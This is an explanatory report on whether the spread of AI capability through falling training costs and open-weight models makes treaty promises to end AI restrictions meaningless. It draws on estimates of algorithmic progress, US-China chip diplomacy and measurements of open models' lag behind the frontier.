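# Whether the spread of AI capability makes promised sunsets on AI restrictions moot

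## What is a promised AI sunset, and why might it not matter?

A promised AI sunset is a term in an international agreement that ends or loosens limits on advanced artificial intelligence, either on a set date or once the parties meet a stated condition. Most researchers who propose such limits want them to end someday, since a permanent ban would give up the technology's benefits along with its dangers. For example, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year term. It models the limit on a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

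The end date of an agreement restricting AI may be the main reason for a country that does not lead in AI to sign, while for a leading country it is one detail among many. But AI capability spreads without anyone's permission as methods improve, costs fall and companies put models online for anyone to download. If that spread gives the other countries what they want before the end date, the promise may be worth nothing to them.

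Few authors have asked directly whether the spread of AI capability makes promised sunsets moot. The relevant work is on the falling cost of AI, downloadable models, export controls and bargaining between states. Most of those authors had other purposes, so conclusions about sunsets are usually inferences from their findings that they did not draw themselves.

### The bargain

An *incumbent* is a state that leads in AI and would keep its lead under the restrictions. The United States is the clear example. An *excluded state* is one that the restrictions keep from building or obtaining the most advanced AI. Indonesia would be one under a treaty that froze the largest training runs, because it has no leading AI laboratory and could not start one during the freeze. The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given time. The model behind the first ChatGPT was close to the frontier in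 late 2022 and is now far behind it.

In the bargain, the excluded state agrees that for a while it will not build giant data centres, host foreign companies that want to escape the limits, or buy smuggled chips. In return, it gets some protection from dangers that would reach it too, and an assurance that its exclusion will end. The incumbents want it to sign because the limits protect nobody if they can be evaded in a state that hasn't signed.

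The excluded state must comply with the restrictions now in return for a promise that they will end later. By the sunset date, the incumbents have already benefited from that compliance, and each further year of restriction preserves their commercial and military lead. They may also sincerely believe that the danger has not passed. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a government is delaying out of caution or because it gains from the delay, and the government itself may not be sure. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one side will later gain from breaking its word.

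The nearest thing to a live sunset in late 2026 is a remark by President Donald Trump about AI chips. US export controls (national rules that forbid sending listed goods abroad, or require a licence for it) keep Blackwell processors, advanced AI chips from the American company Nvidia, out of China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*, Trump told Fox News in November that he would allow the sales "in two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better. Nothing was signed and the remark isn't binding, but it resembles a sunset that takes effect once the chips are no longer the best.

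Such a promise may also carry little weight. Trump's term ends in January 2029, just over two years after the interview, so he would be out of office by the three-year mark. Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren have meanwhile moved a bill into the final negotiations over the annual defence package. It would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump has less room to deliver on his promises since his party lost both chambers of Congress in November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026), Trump said in early December that two better chips were coming "fairly soon" and that China should not have access to the technology. If both statements hold, China will get Blackwell at about the time that access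 to it stops mattering.

### China on both sides

China is excluded in the chip case, but it is an incumbent relative to most of the world. According to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Trump described the two countries at a White House briefing on 20 November as the only leading players in AI, with the United States first and China second. If Washington and Beijing agreed to freeze the AI frontier, China would keep its second place, and Brazil or Kenya would live under a limit that the two of them had set. Finke's hypothetical agreement likewise includes the NATO members and China and possibly leaves out weaker states.

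Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while the United States keeps its technological advantage. That fairly describes China's position as both an incumbent and an excluded state. China's offer to third countries also fits this position. According to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025), a Reuters story, Xi Jinping told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025 that a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization could make AI a "public good for the international community". China is short of the best chips, so it has reason to favour rules that promise access to everybody. It also has good models and can gain friends by sharing them. But its offer doesn't show whether Beijing would want a prompt sunset for others under a treaty that protected its own lead.

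### Three answers

*Diffusion* is the spread of an AI capability, by any route, from those who first reach it to others. For example, programming skill has diffused if a university has to rent a model from an American company for it this year, but in two years runs an equally good model on its own servers. One route is the *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has released its best-known models this way. A closed model, by contrast, is available only through its owner's service.

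Some readers will think the spread of AI capability makes a promised sunset irrelevant. If the sunset is five years away and the capability can be downloaded in two, the promise adds nothing. Trump made a version of this argument about hardware on 20 November, when he said that if the United States refuses to sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The argument is strongest for a state that wants a fixed capability, such as good translation into its own languages or software that reads X-rays as well as a specialist does. Once the state has that capability, it has no reason to care what the treaty promises about it.

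The reply is that only older AI spreads, while the frontier keeps moving. The inputs that advance it, above all advanced chips and the data centres that house them, stay in few hands. On this view, a sunset offers something that downloads cannot, the chance to work at the frontier. Some governments act as if they believe this. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes developing countries as calling for fair access to computing power, chips, data centres and cloud capacity. Those calls suggest that free models are not enough, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because a country needs chips to run a downloaded model as well as to train a new one.

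How far the frontier moves depends on whom the restriction binds. Export controls bind only the excluded states, so the incumbents keep advancing. A cap on training also binds the incumbents, which makes them easier to catch. A sunset would therefore probably matter less to the excluded states under a strict cap than under export controls, at least on the day it takes effect. After that, the incumbents could pull ahead again because they own most of the chips.

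An incumbent government that sees its lead shrinking may try to stop the spread of AI capability by controlling more chips, closing off remote access to them or discouraging companies from publishing their models. Excluded states would then gain less through diffusion and need the promised access more. They would also trust the promise less, because they had just seen the incumbents change the rules.

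A possible example came on 16 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. On the 20th Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad at all. These moves may not have been a response to the spread of AI capability, since governments tighten controls for several reasons at once. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei told CNA that the dispute over chips looked more like a power struggle inside Trump's cabinet than a broad confrontation with China.

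### What "moot" can mean

Someone who calls a sunset moot may mean that the excluded state no longer needs the promise, because it already has what the promise would bring. They may instead mean that the state still needs the access but no longer believes that the incumbents will grant it. Or they may mean that the agreement collapses before the promise falls due, perhaps because a country outside it has caught up and the members no longer see the point of holding back. A collapse may even free the excluded state sooner than the sunset would have, but the sunset would not be the cause.

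People tend to confuse these three problems, which call for different remedies. If a state doesn't need the promise, the incumbents will have to offer it something else, such as money or help with safety. If it doesn't believe the promise, they will have to offer guarantees that penalize them for breaking it. Neither remedy does much if the agreement collapses, and only a lasting agreement helps with that.

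A small piece of arithmetic keeps them apart. It comes from no published model and is only a way of seeing which quantity each argument is about. From the excluded state's point of view, the promise is worth roughly

worth = s × p × (A − D)

where A is the value of the AI it would have on the sunset date if the incumbents kept their word, D is the value of what it would have by then through diffusion alone, s is the chance that the agreement still stands on that date, and p is the chance that the incumbents then honour it. The promise is unneeded when D catches up with A, unbelieved when p is near zero, and overtaken by collapse when s is near zero.

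With invented numbers, let A be 100 and D be 60, so that 40 is at stake, and let s be 0.8 and p be 0.5. The promise is then worth 16. Suppose the incumbents then tighten their controls, so that diffusion supplies only 30 and the stake rises to 70. If the excluded state sees the rules change and lowers p to 0.2, the promise is worth about 11. The sunset matters more because more is at stake, but the promise is worth less because the excluded state trusts it less. Other numbers would give other results. If p fell only to 0.4, the promise would be worth about 22, more than before.

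### Where the talks stand in December 2026

No treaty of this kind is in force. There are only talks between the United States and China about AI accidents and misuse, and public accounts of them include nothing about when restrictions might end for third countries.

The most specific text is a White House fact sheet from September, when Xi visited Washington. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (super intelligence, or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI), with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave a vaguer account, saying the two leaders had agreed to make good use of dialogue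 on AI and to prevent its misuse together (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026).

Officials raised expectations before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the official Chinese summary, published in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. But the summary doesn't mention guardrails, the incident channel or chips, and its "action plan" concerns the relationship as a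 whole. The White House had not published its own summary when CNA reported on the meeting.

The more interesting claims were made orally. KJZZ reported that Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would contain or when they would be set up. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted Bessent telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but it was about peace and nuclear weapons.

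At the summit, Trump told the APEC leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A day earlier, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk". Trump's two positions are compatible if he means that two powers may agree on limits but a wider body may not. That arrangement is worse for excluded states, because the leading powers would promise them a sunset without giving them a say in its terms. Even talks between the two powers may stall. Guo told CNA that their chances had probably shrunk since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

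The next occasion is the summit of the G20, the group of large economies, which has not yet taken place as of early December. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) gives its dates as 14 and 15 December. NDTV Profit reports that the American hosts have put deployment of AI ahead of safety guardrails on the agenda. It expects India to argue for open-source AI and for computing capacity that poorer countries can access, which would be a request for access now rather than after a waiting period.

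## How quickly does a given AI capability become cheaper to reach?

Training a model to a given level of ability costs less every year, so an excluded state, or a company or university in it, can eventually pay for the training without outside help. The faster the cost falls, the sooner this happens.

The cost of reaching a given AI capability can fall steeply. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of software that sorts photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection. Training it to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

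### Cheaper chips and better methods

Part of the fall in cost comes from hardware. The calculation used to train a model, called *training compute*, is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of FLOP a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years.

The rest comes from *algorithmic efficiency*, or how much capability a method yields per unit of compute. In image recognition, the compute needed for that 93% score halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The effects of the two causes multiply, so if a dollar buys twice as much compute and a better method needs half as much, reaching the same score costs a quarter of what it did.

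The cost of reaching a given AI capability falls less smoothly than a yearly rate suggests. In the conference version of their paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) note that better methods usually arrive as separate inventions, with little progress in between. New chips also lower the cost, and export controls can keep them out of excluded states more easily than they can keep out a published method.

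### Why the leaders can stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues model performance in two steps. An investment i buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h depends on the hardware, and that compute yields performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the algorithms. Combining the two gives p = f_a(f_h(i)), a curve of performance against investment.

Improvements in hardware or methods always have two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the *access effect*), and a given sum buys more performance for everyone who spends it (the *performance effect*).

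They illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with a particular useful ability, "Capability X". After one round of improvement the large investor can, after another the company can, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large investor has moved on to abilities that the other two lack, so the order of the three stays the same.

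*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary for policymakers by Heim and Pilz, calls the time between the leader reaching a capability and many others reproducing it a "critical period". Heim and Pilz were concerned about misuse and wanted governments to use this period to prepare defences. For an excluded state, the same period is how long it has to wait for the capability.

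The model makes simplifying assumptions that the paper later relaxes. The first is that everybody's spending stays constant. AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among those already spending most. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The second assumption is that everybody learns of better methods at once. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Relaxing these two assumptions widens the leaders' advantage. The third is that actors can use only AI models they have trained themselves. Relaxing it helps the followers, since some companies publish their models and spies can steal others.

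The leaders can also reach a point where better performance adds little value. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and spending more would not make it noticeably more useful. In such tasks the followers catch up. But where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading or litigation, even a slight lead can be worth a great deal. The same is probably true of military rivalry, though the paper doesn't include it as an example.

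### Why cheaper training has not meant less spending

If training gets cheaper, leading AI companies might spend less on it, which would let followers narrow the gap. Many commentators expected AI companies to buy fewer chips after DeepSeek showed how cheaply it could train a strong model. An essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argues that cheaper training leads companies to buy more. Better methods make a giant training run a better investment because it yields a better model than it would have before. Cheaper AI can also replace other things that firms pay for, above all labour, so they buy more of it.

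Economists call this a rebound. In the best-known version, the Jevons paradox, more efficient use of a fuel raises total consumption of it, though most studies of modern energy markets find that savings outweigh the rebound. The essay relies instead on AI's own record, in which spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods kept improving. That record shows that efficiency gains did not stop the growth, but not how much spending would have grown without them.

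Rebounds can also end. Spending on computing infrastructure reached about 1% of GDP by 2000 and then shrank relative to the economy, plausibly because most buyers already had what they needed. If AI stalled at the level of a good chatbot, better methods would mainly make chatbots cheaper, and the leaders would have little reason to keep raising their budgets. Excluded states would then catch up without any sunset. The essay predicts the reverse, because AI that can do most remote work would have a far larger market than phones or office computers did.

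### How fast the methods improve

The length of the wait depends on how much less compute a given capability takes each year, a figure researchers know poorly.

The most cited estimate is that the compute needed to reach a fixed test score fell about 3x a year, halving about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months). It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well a model predicts what comes next in two standard bodies of text. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and not the later training that turns the model into an assistant or teaches it to reason step by step.

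Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. GPT-4, as of March 2023, stands at 1.60 on it and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the amount that extra compute helps, and b the quality of everything else, meaning methods and data.

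Estimating k required models that a developer had trained by the same recipe at different sizes. Three such families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to using e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year.

That calculation depends almost entirely on k, which was estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4x and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20x, a difference the researchers could not explain. Their estimates range from 1x, which would mean no progress, to 50x. The central estimate rose to about 9x when they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models.

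The highest estimate comes from MIRI, the group whose draft treaty Finke used. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the first model to reach each capability level and the later models that did so with less compute than any before them, then fits a line through these record-holders. The compute figures come from Epoch AI and the scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16x a year across levels. The weighted average was 57x, which the title rounds up.

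Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2x to about 30,000x, so the method is fragile. One critic, in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, had made the trend lines start too high. The author reran the numbers without them, and the average was 44x and the median still 16x. The critic withdrew that objection. Other objections remained, including that developers increasingly tune new models to the tests and that models that reason at length shift some of the compute from training to use.

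The two nevertheless made similar forecasts. The author forecast that matching one of DeepSeek's September 2025 models a year later would take 20x less compute, and the critic forecast about 13x less. The author's overall estimate was also 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

Much of the disagreement between the published figures comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded models made by *distillation*, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, to measure what compute alone achieves. MIRI's author included them, since a developer who is catching up will use whatever stronger models exist. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the stronger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute.

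The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a sunset, because an excluded state wants to repeat what somebody else has already done, by any method. It is also the least certain. The calculation uses the cheapest model at each capability level, so it tends to select models that look too cheap because of an error. Ho and colleagues (2025) did almost the same calculation in an appendix, got about 10x, and considered the result quite unreliable.

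Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that a given capability becomes 10x cheaper to reach each year, counting every stage of training. The 80% interval runs from 2x to 50x, and the evidence is poor by the article's own account. Its author also worked on some of the estimates in this section. 10x seems a sensible middle figure, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

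### Old abilities get cheaper to use while new ones get dearer

Many excluded states will never train a large model but will run one that somebody else trained, and the cost of running a model follows its own trend. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) calculated the cost of running models on full benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by 5x to 10x a year.

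Cheaper chips account for part of that, and competition among sellers for another part. To exclude the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because rival hosts can offer the same one. They also removed the gains in hardware and attributed the remaining improvement, about 3x a year, to better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, compares this with the 2024 pre-training estimate and a guess of 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The three figures are close, but the match proves little because one is for running a finished model, one is for pre-training and one is a guess.

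Over the same period, the price of running frontier models rose 3x to 18x a year. The newest models are bigger, and many write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for that reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles. On one set of difficult science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per test.

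A small country may therefore soon be able to afford AI that was the best available a year or two ago but still struggle to pay for today's best. This affects the value of the promised sunset as well as the wait for it. Even if the incumbents keep their word, an excluded state may be unable to afford frontier AI when the restrictions end.

The price also fell fastest for the highest scores. On the same science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by 31x a year, and that of the lowest by only 1.7x. Models are shrinking too. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found that, among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to average 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. That score is modest, since the best model on the list scored 52%, and developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Still, smaller models run on ordinary computers, which US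 export controls do not cover.

### A ten-year sunset, by way of illustration

Suppose that a frontier model costs C to train, that an excluded state can spend B, and that the cost of matching the model falls by a factor of f each year. The state can afford to match it after

ln(C/B) / ln(f) years.

This example uses invented values of $500 million for C and $20 million for B, and only their ratio of 25 matters. The last column shows how far the frontier would move in the meantime at the pace Ho and colleagues (2025) measured, 0.55 units a year on their scale. For comparison, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4.

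| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Years until $20 million is enough | Frontier's advance by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 0.8 | 0.4 |

All of these waits are far shorter than a ten-year sunset. Costs would have to fall by less than 1.4x a year for the wait to last ten years. Hardware improvements alone have cut costs at about that rate, so even if methods stopped improving, the state could match the model after about nine years, provided it could buy the new chips.

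The conclusion holds even with a less favourable ratio. If the frontier model cost $10 billion and the state still had $20 million, the wait at 3x would be 5.7 years. But the formula covers only the compute for the final training run, not failed experiments, data or, most importantly, engineers. Pilz and colleagues stress that large training runs need skilled people as well as chips. A country without those people would have to wait longer than the table's estimates or use somebody else's model.

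At the end of its wait, the state has a model that used to be at the frontier. In the 6x case, the leaders are by then ahead by about the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That distance may also grow. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that better methods and data would add only about 0.3 units a year to what a fixed amount of compute can achieve. The frontier advances by 0.55 units a year, and the rest of that gain comes from using more compute. On their figures, a state that keeps paying for the same amount of compute starts about half a unit behind and is three units behind after ten years. It would then have roughly what the leaders had between the fourth and fifth years of the agreement.

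The access effect eventually brings every old capability within the state's reach, but the state still falls further behind as long as the leaders are free to use more compute. If a treaty held everyone's training compute constant, the gap on these figures would stay at about half a unit, and the state could close it by spending enough to reach the cap.

### Would the fall continue under a treaty?

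None of these rates can hold for ten years. At 6x a year, the $500 million model would cost about $8 by the sunset, and at 60x it would cost less than a billionth of a dollar. The frontier trend can't last that long either. To keep gaining 0.55 units a year, the leaders would need about 4.5 times as much compute each year as the year before. After ten years, a single training run would cost tens of trillions of dollars, even with chips improving at their usual pace. The short waits in the table are much easier to believe because they require only one to three years of continued progress.

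A treaty that capped everybody's training could slow that progress, because it would slow the frontier work that cheaper methods come from.

After a treaty cap takes effect, an excluded state could probably keep catching up by distillation for a while, because the existing models it is trying to match can serve as teachers. But the models' owners could refuse it access. Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models, and governments could demand that companies do the same to whole countries.

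New methods look more vulnerable to a cap on compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team describes the team's review of past breakthroughs and its own small tests. The team found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from small versions. A cap would presumably make such discoveries rarer.

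Some evidence also suggests that much of past progress came from scaling up old inventions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient in tiny training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times that size. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP implies a gain of over 20,000 times. If that is right, much of the measured improvement would fade once training runs stopped growing. Developers with small budgets would also gain less from each new method than those with large ones, so the table would understate the wait for the poorest states.

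The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, though, so the large figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which the theory explains poorly. Better training data is the likelier reason, and it does not obviously depend on giant training runs.

A cap might even speed up research into efficiency, though this is only a guess. Laboratories that may not train bigger models would have a strong reason to get more out of the compute they are allowed, unless the treaty restricted that research too. The resulting methods would be useful to a state with a small budget if it learned of them, but a cap would not make laboratories that already keep their methods secret more open.

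A strict treaty seems likely to slow this fall somewhat, and how much that matters depends on the length of the sunset. If the yearly fall dropped from 6x to 2x, the state in the example would wait 4.6 years instead of 1.8, which is less than half of a ten-year sunset and slightly less than the five years Finke recommends. At 1.5x it would wait almost eight years. A ten-year sunset would still come too late to help with that model, but a five-year one would give the state access about three years sooner.

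## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

An excluded state that downloads its AI instead of training it has to wait until someone publishes a model as good as those the leaders already had. Most measurements put that wait between three and ten months, far shorter than the five-year term that Finke recommends.

Researchers describe the distance in two ways. The *lag* is how long a follower takes to reach a capability level after the frontier has reached it. The *capability gap* is the difference in measured capability between leader and follower at one moment. If the leader scores 70 on a test today and the follower scores 60, the gap is 10 points. If the leader first scored 60 in April, the lag is the time since April.

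### Counting the months

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-4, which is nearly two and a half years older, scores about 126. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been three months behind the frontier on average since January 2023, with a gap of about 7 points. When it repeated the analysis for January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11).

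For each day in the period, the researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available. They found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than it, and counted the time since that date as the day's lag. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled test results. They treated the frontier model as significantly better unless the open model beat it in at least 5% of those recalculations.

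That rule is lenient, since a model can pass it while losing 95% of the comparisons. A stricter rule, which required the open model to have the higher central estimate, raised the average lag for 2026 from four months to six. That difference is larger than the increase from three months to four, so the increase is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, from 3 December 2026. It uses an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models across years. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because nobody had published a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

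Measuring the lag only on release days therefore understates it. If each new open model is two months behind when it appears, and a new one appears every two months, the average lag over all days is three months.

Leading models' scores also rise in jumps, so an open model rarely matches an earlier closed model's score exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing the open model with the closed model that scores just above it makes the lag look too short, and using the one just below makes it look too long. Fitting a smooth line to each group avoids this choice. Raschka compared each open model with a closed model that scored the same or higher, so his lags are probably a little short.

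Estimates of the gap also depend on the choice of tests. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) compared models of every age on current hard tests in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, came out 9.8 months behind, level only with Claude 3 Opus. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) used tests that were popular when the models came out and judged DeepSeek V3 a match for GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

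Cloutier and colleagues also think that an average hides how the lag changes. In their account, a leading company pulls ahead with a new kind of model, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, released in September 2024. They took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the current period, in which models work as agents on long tasks. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves each period, but there have been only three periods, and they chose where each one began.

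### Public and private tests

Developers can tune their models to tests with public questions, and those questions may also end up in the training data by accident. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder at raising public scores. Its index relies on public results, so it probably underestimates how far open-weight models lag.

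A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, suggests that the effect is large. For each score threshold, usually set at every 5% of the score, the analysts measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and then grew, which is the opposite of the newsletter's trend.

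The lag estimated from private tests may be somewhat too long. People who run these tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models so that the developers don't see the questions, and a host that sets a model up badly makes it look weaker. The analysts also had to judge which models crossed each threshold first, since few tests cover every model.

Still, the longer lag is probably the better guide for a state that wants AI for real work, because real work resembles an unpublished test. Cloutier and colleagues, for example, scored the open model Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5 on their own tests but still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic built around Fable.

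### Some skills spread faster than others

Researchers have compared open-weight models with the frontier most closely on hacking. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models the institute had tested in 2025.

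AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks without help. On one attack, which has 32 steps and which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

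DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier of hacking ability. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on that test, which is outside AISI's headline range. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

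According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. Z.ai reported these figures itself. They suggest that a follower can match the leader on one part of a job while remaining far behind on the next, so how long a state must wait for a comparable model depends on which part it needs.

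Other estimates for hacking are close to AISI's. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that range for GLM-5.3 on a hacking-only version of Epoch AI's index. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. The lag also appears outside hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing the institute's studies, gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

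### Models that leaders hold back

All these counts start when a closed model becomes public, or at least when outsiders can test it, but the companies have the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They assume that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5 in June. On that assumption, Amazon's Ergo was about 289 days behind what Anthropic had internally, not 175.

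Companies behind the frontier also delay releasing their models, which partly offsets the effect of the leaders' delays. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Nobody outside the companies knows whether leaders or followers wait longer.

A company can also give a few customers access to a model without putting it on general sale, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview to organisations that defend computer systems. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had a similarly strong ability to build complete attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the five-month gap fits independent estimates. The gap would have been shorter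 if counted from when a comparable closed model went on general sale.

The right date to start measuring the lag depends on why the excluded state cares about it. The release date is right if the state wants to know how much better a service it could buy in an open market. But if it fears the incumbents' military or commercial power, it should count from the day they had the model, and by that measure most published lags are some months too short.

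### China's distance from the United States

Epoch AI separately estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the frontier since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of its index in that time has come from the United States.

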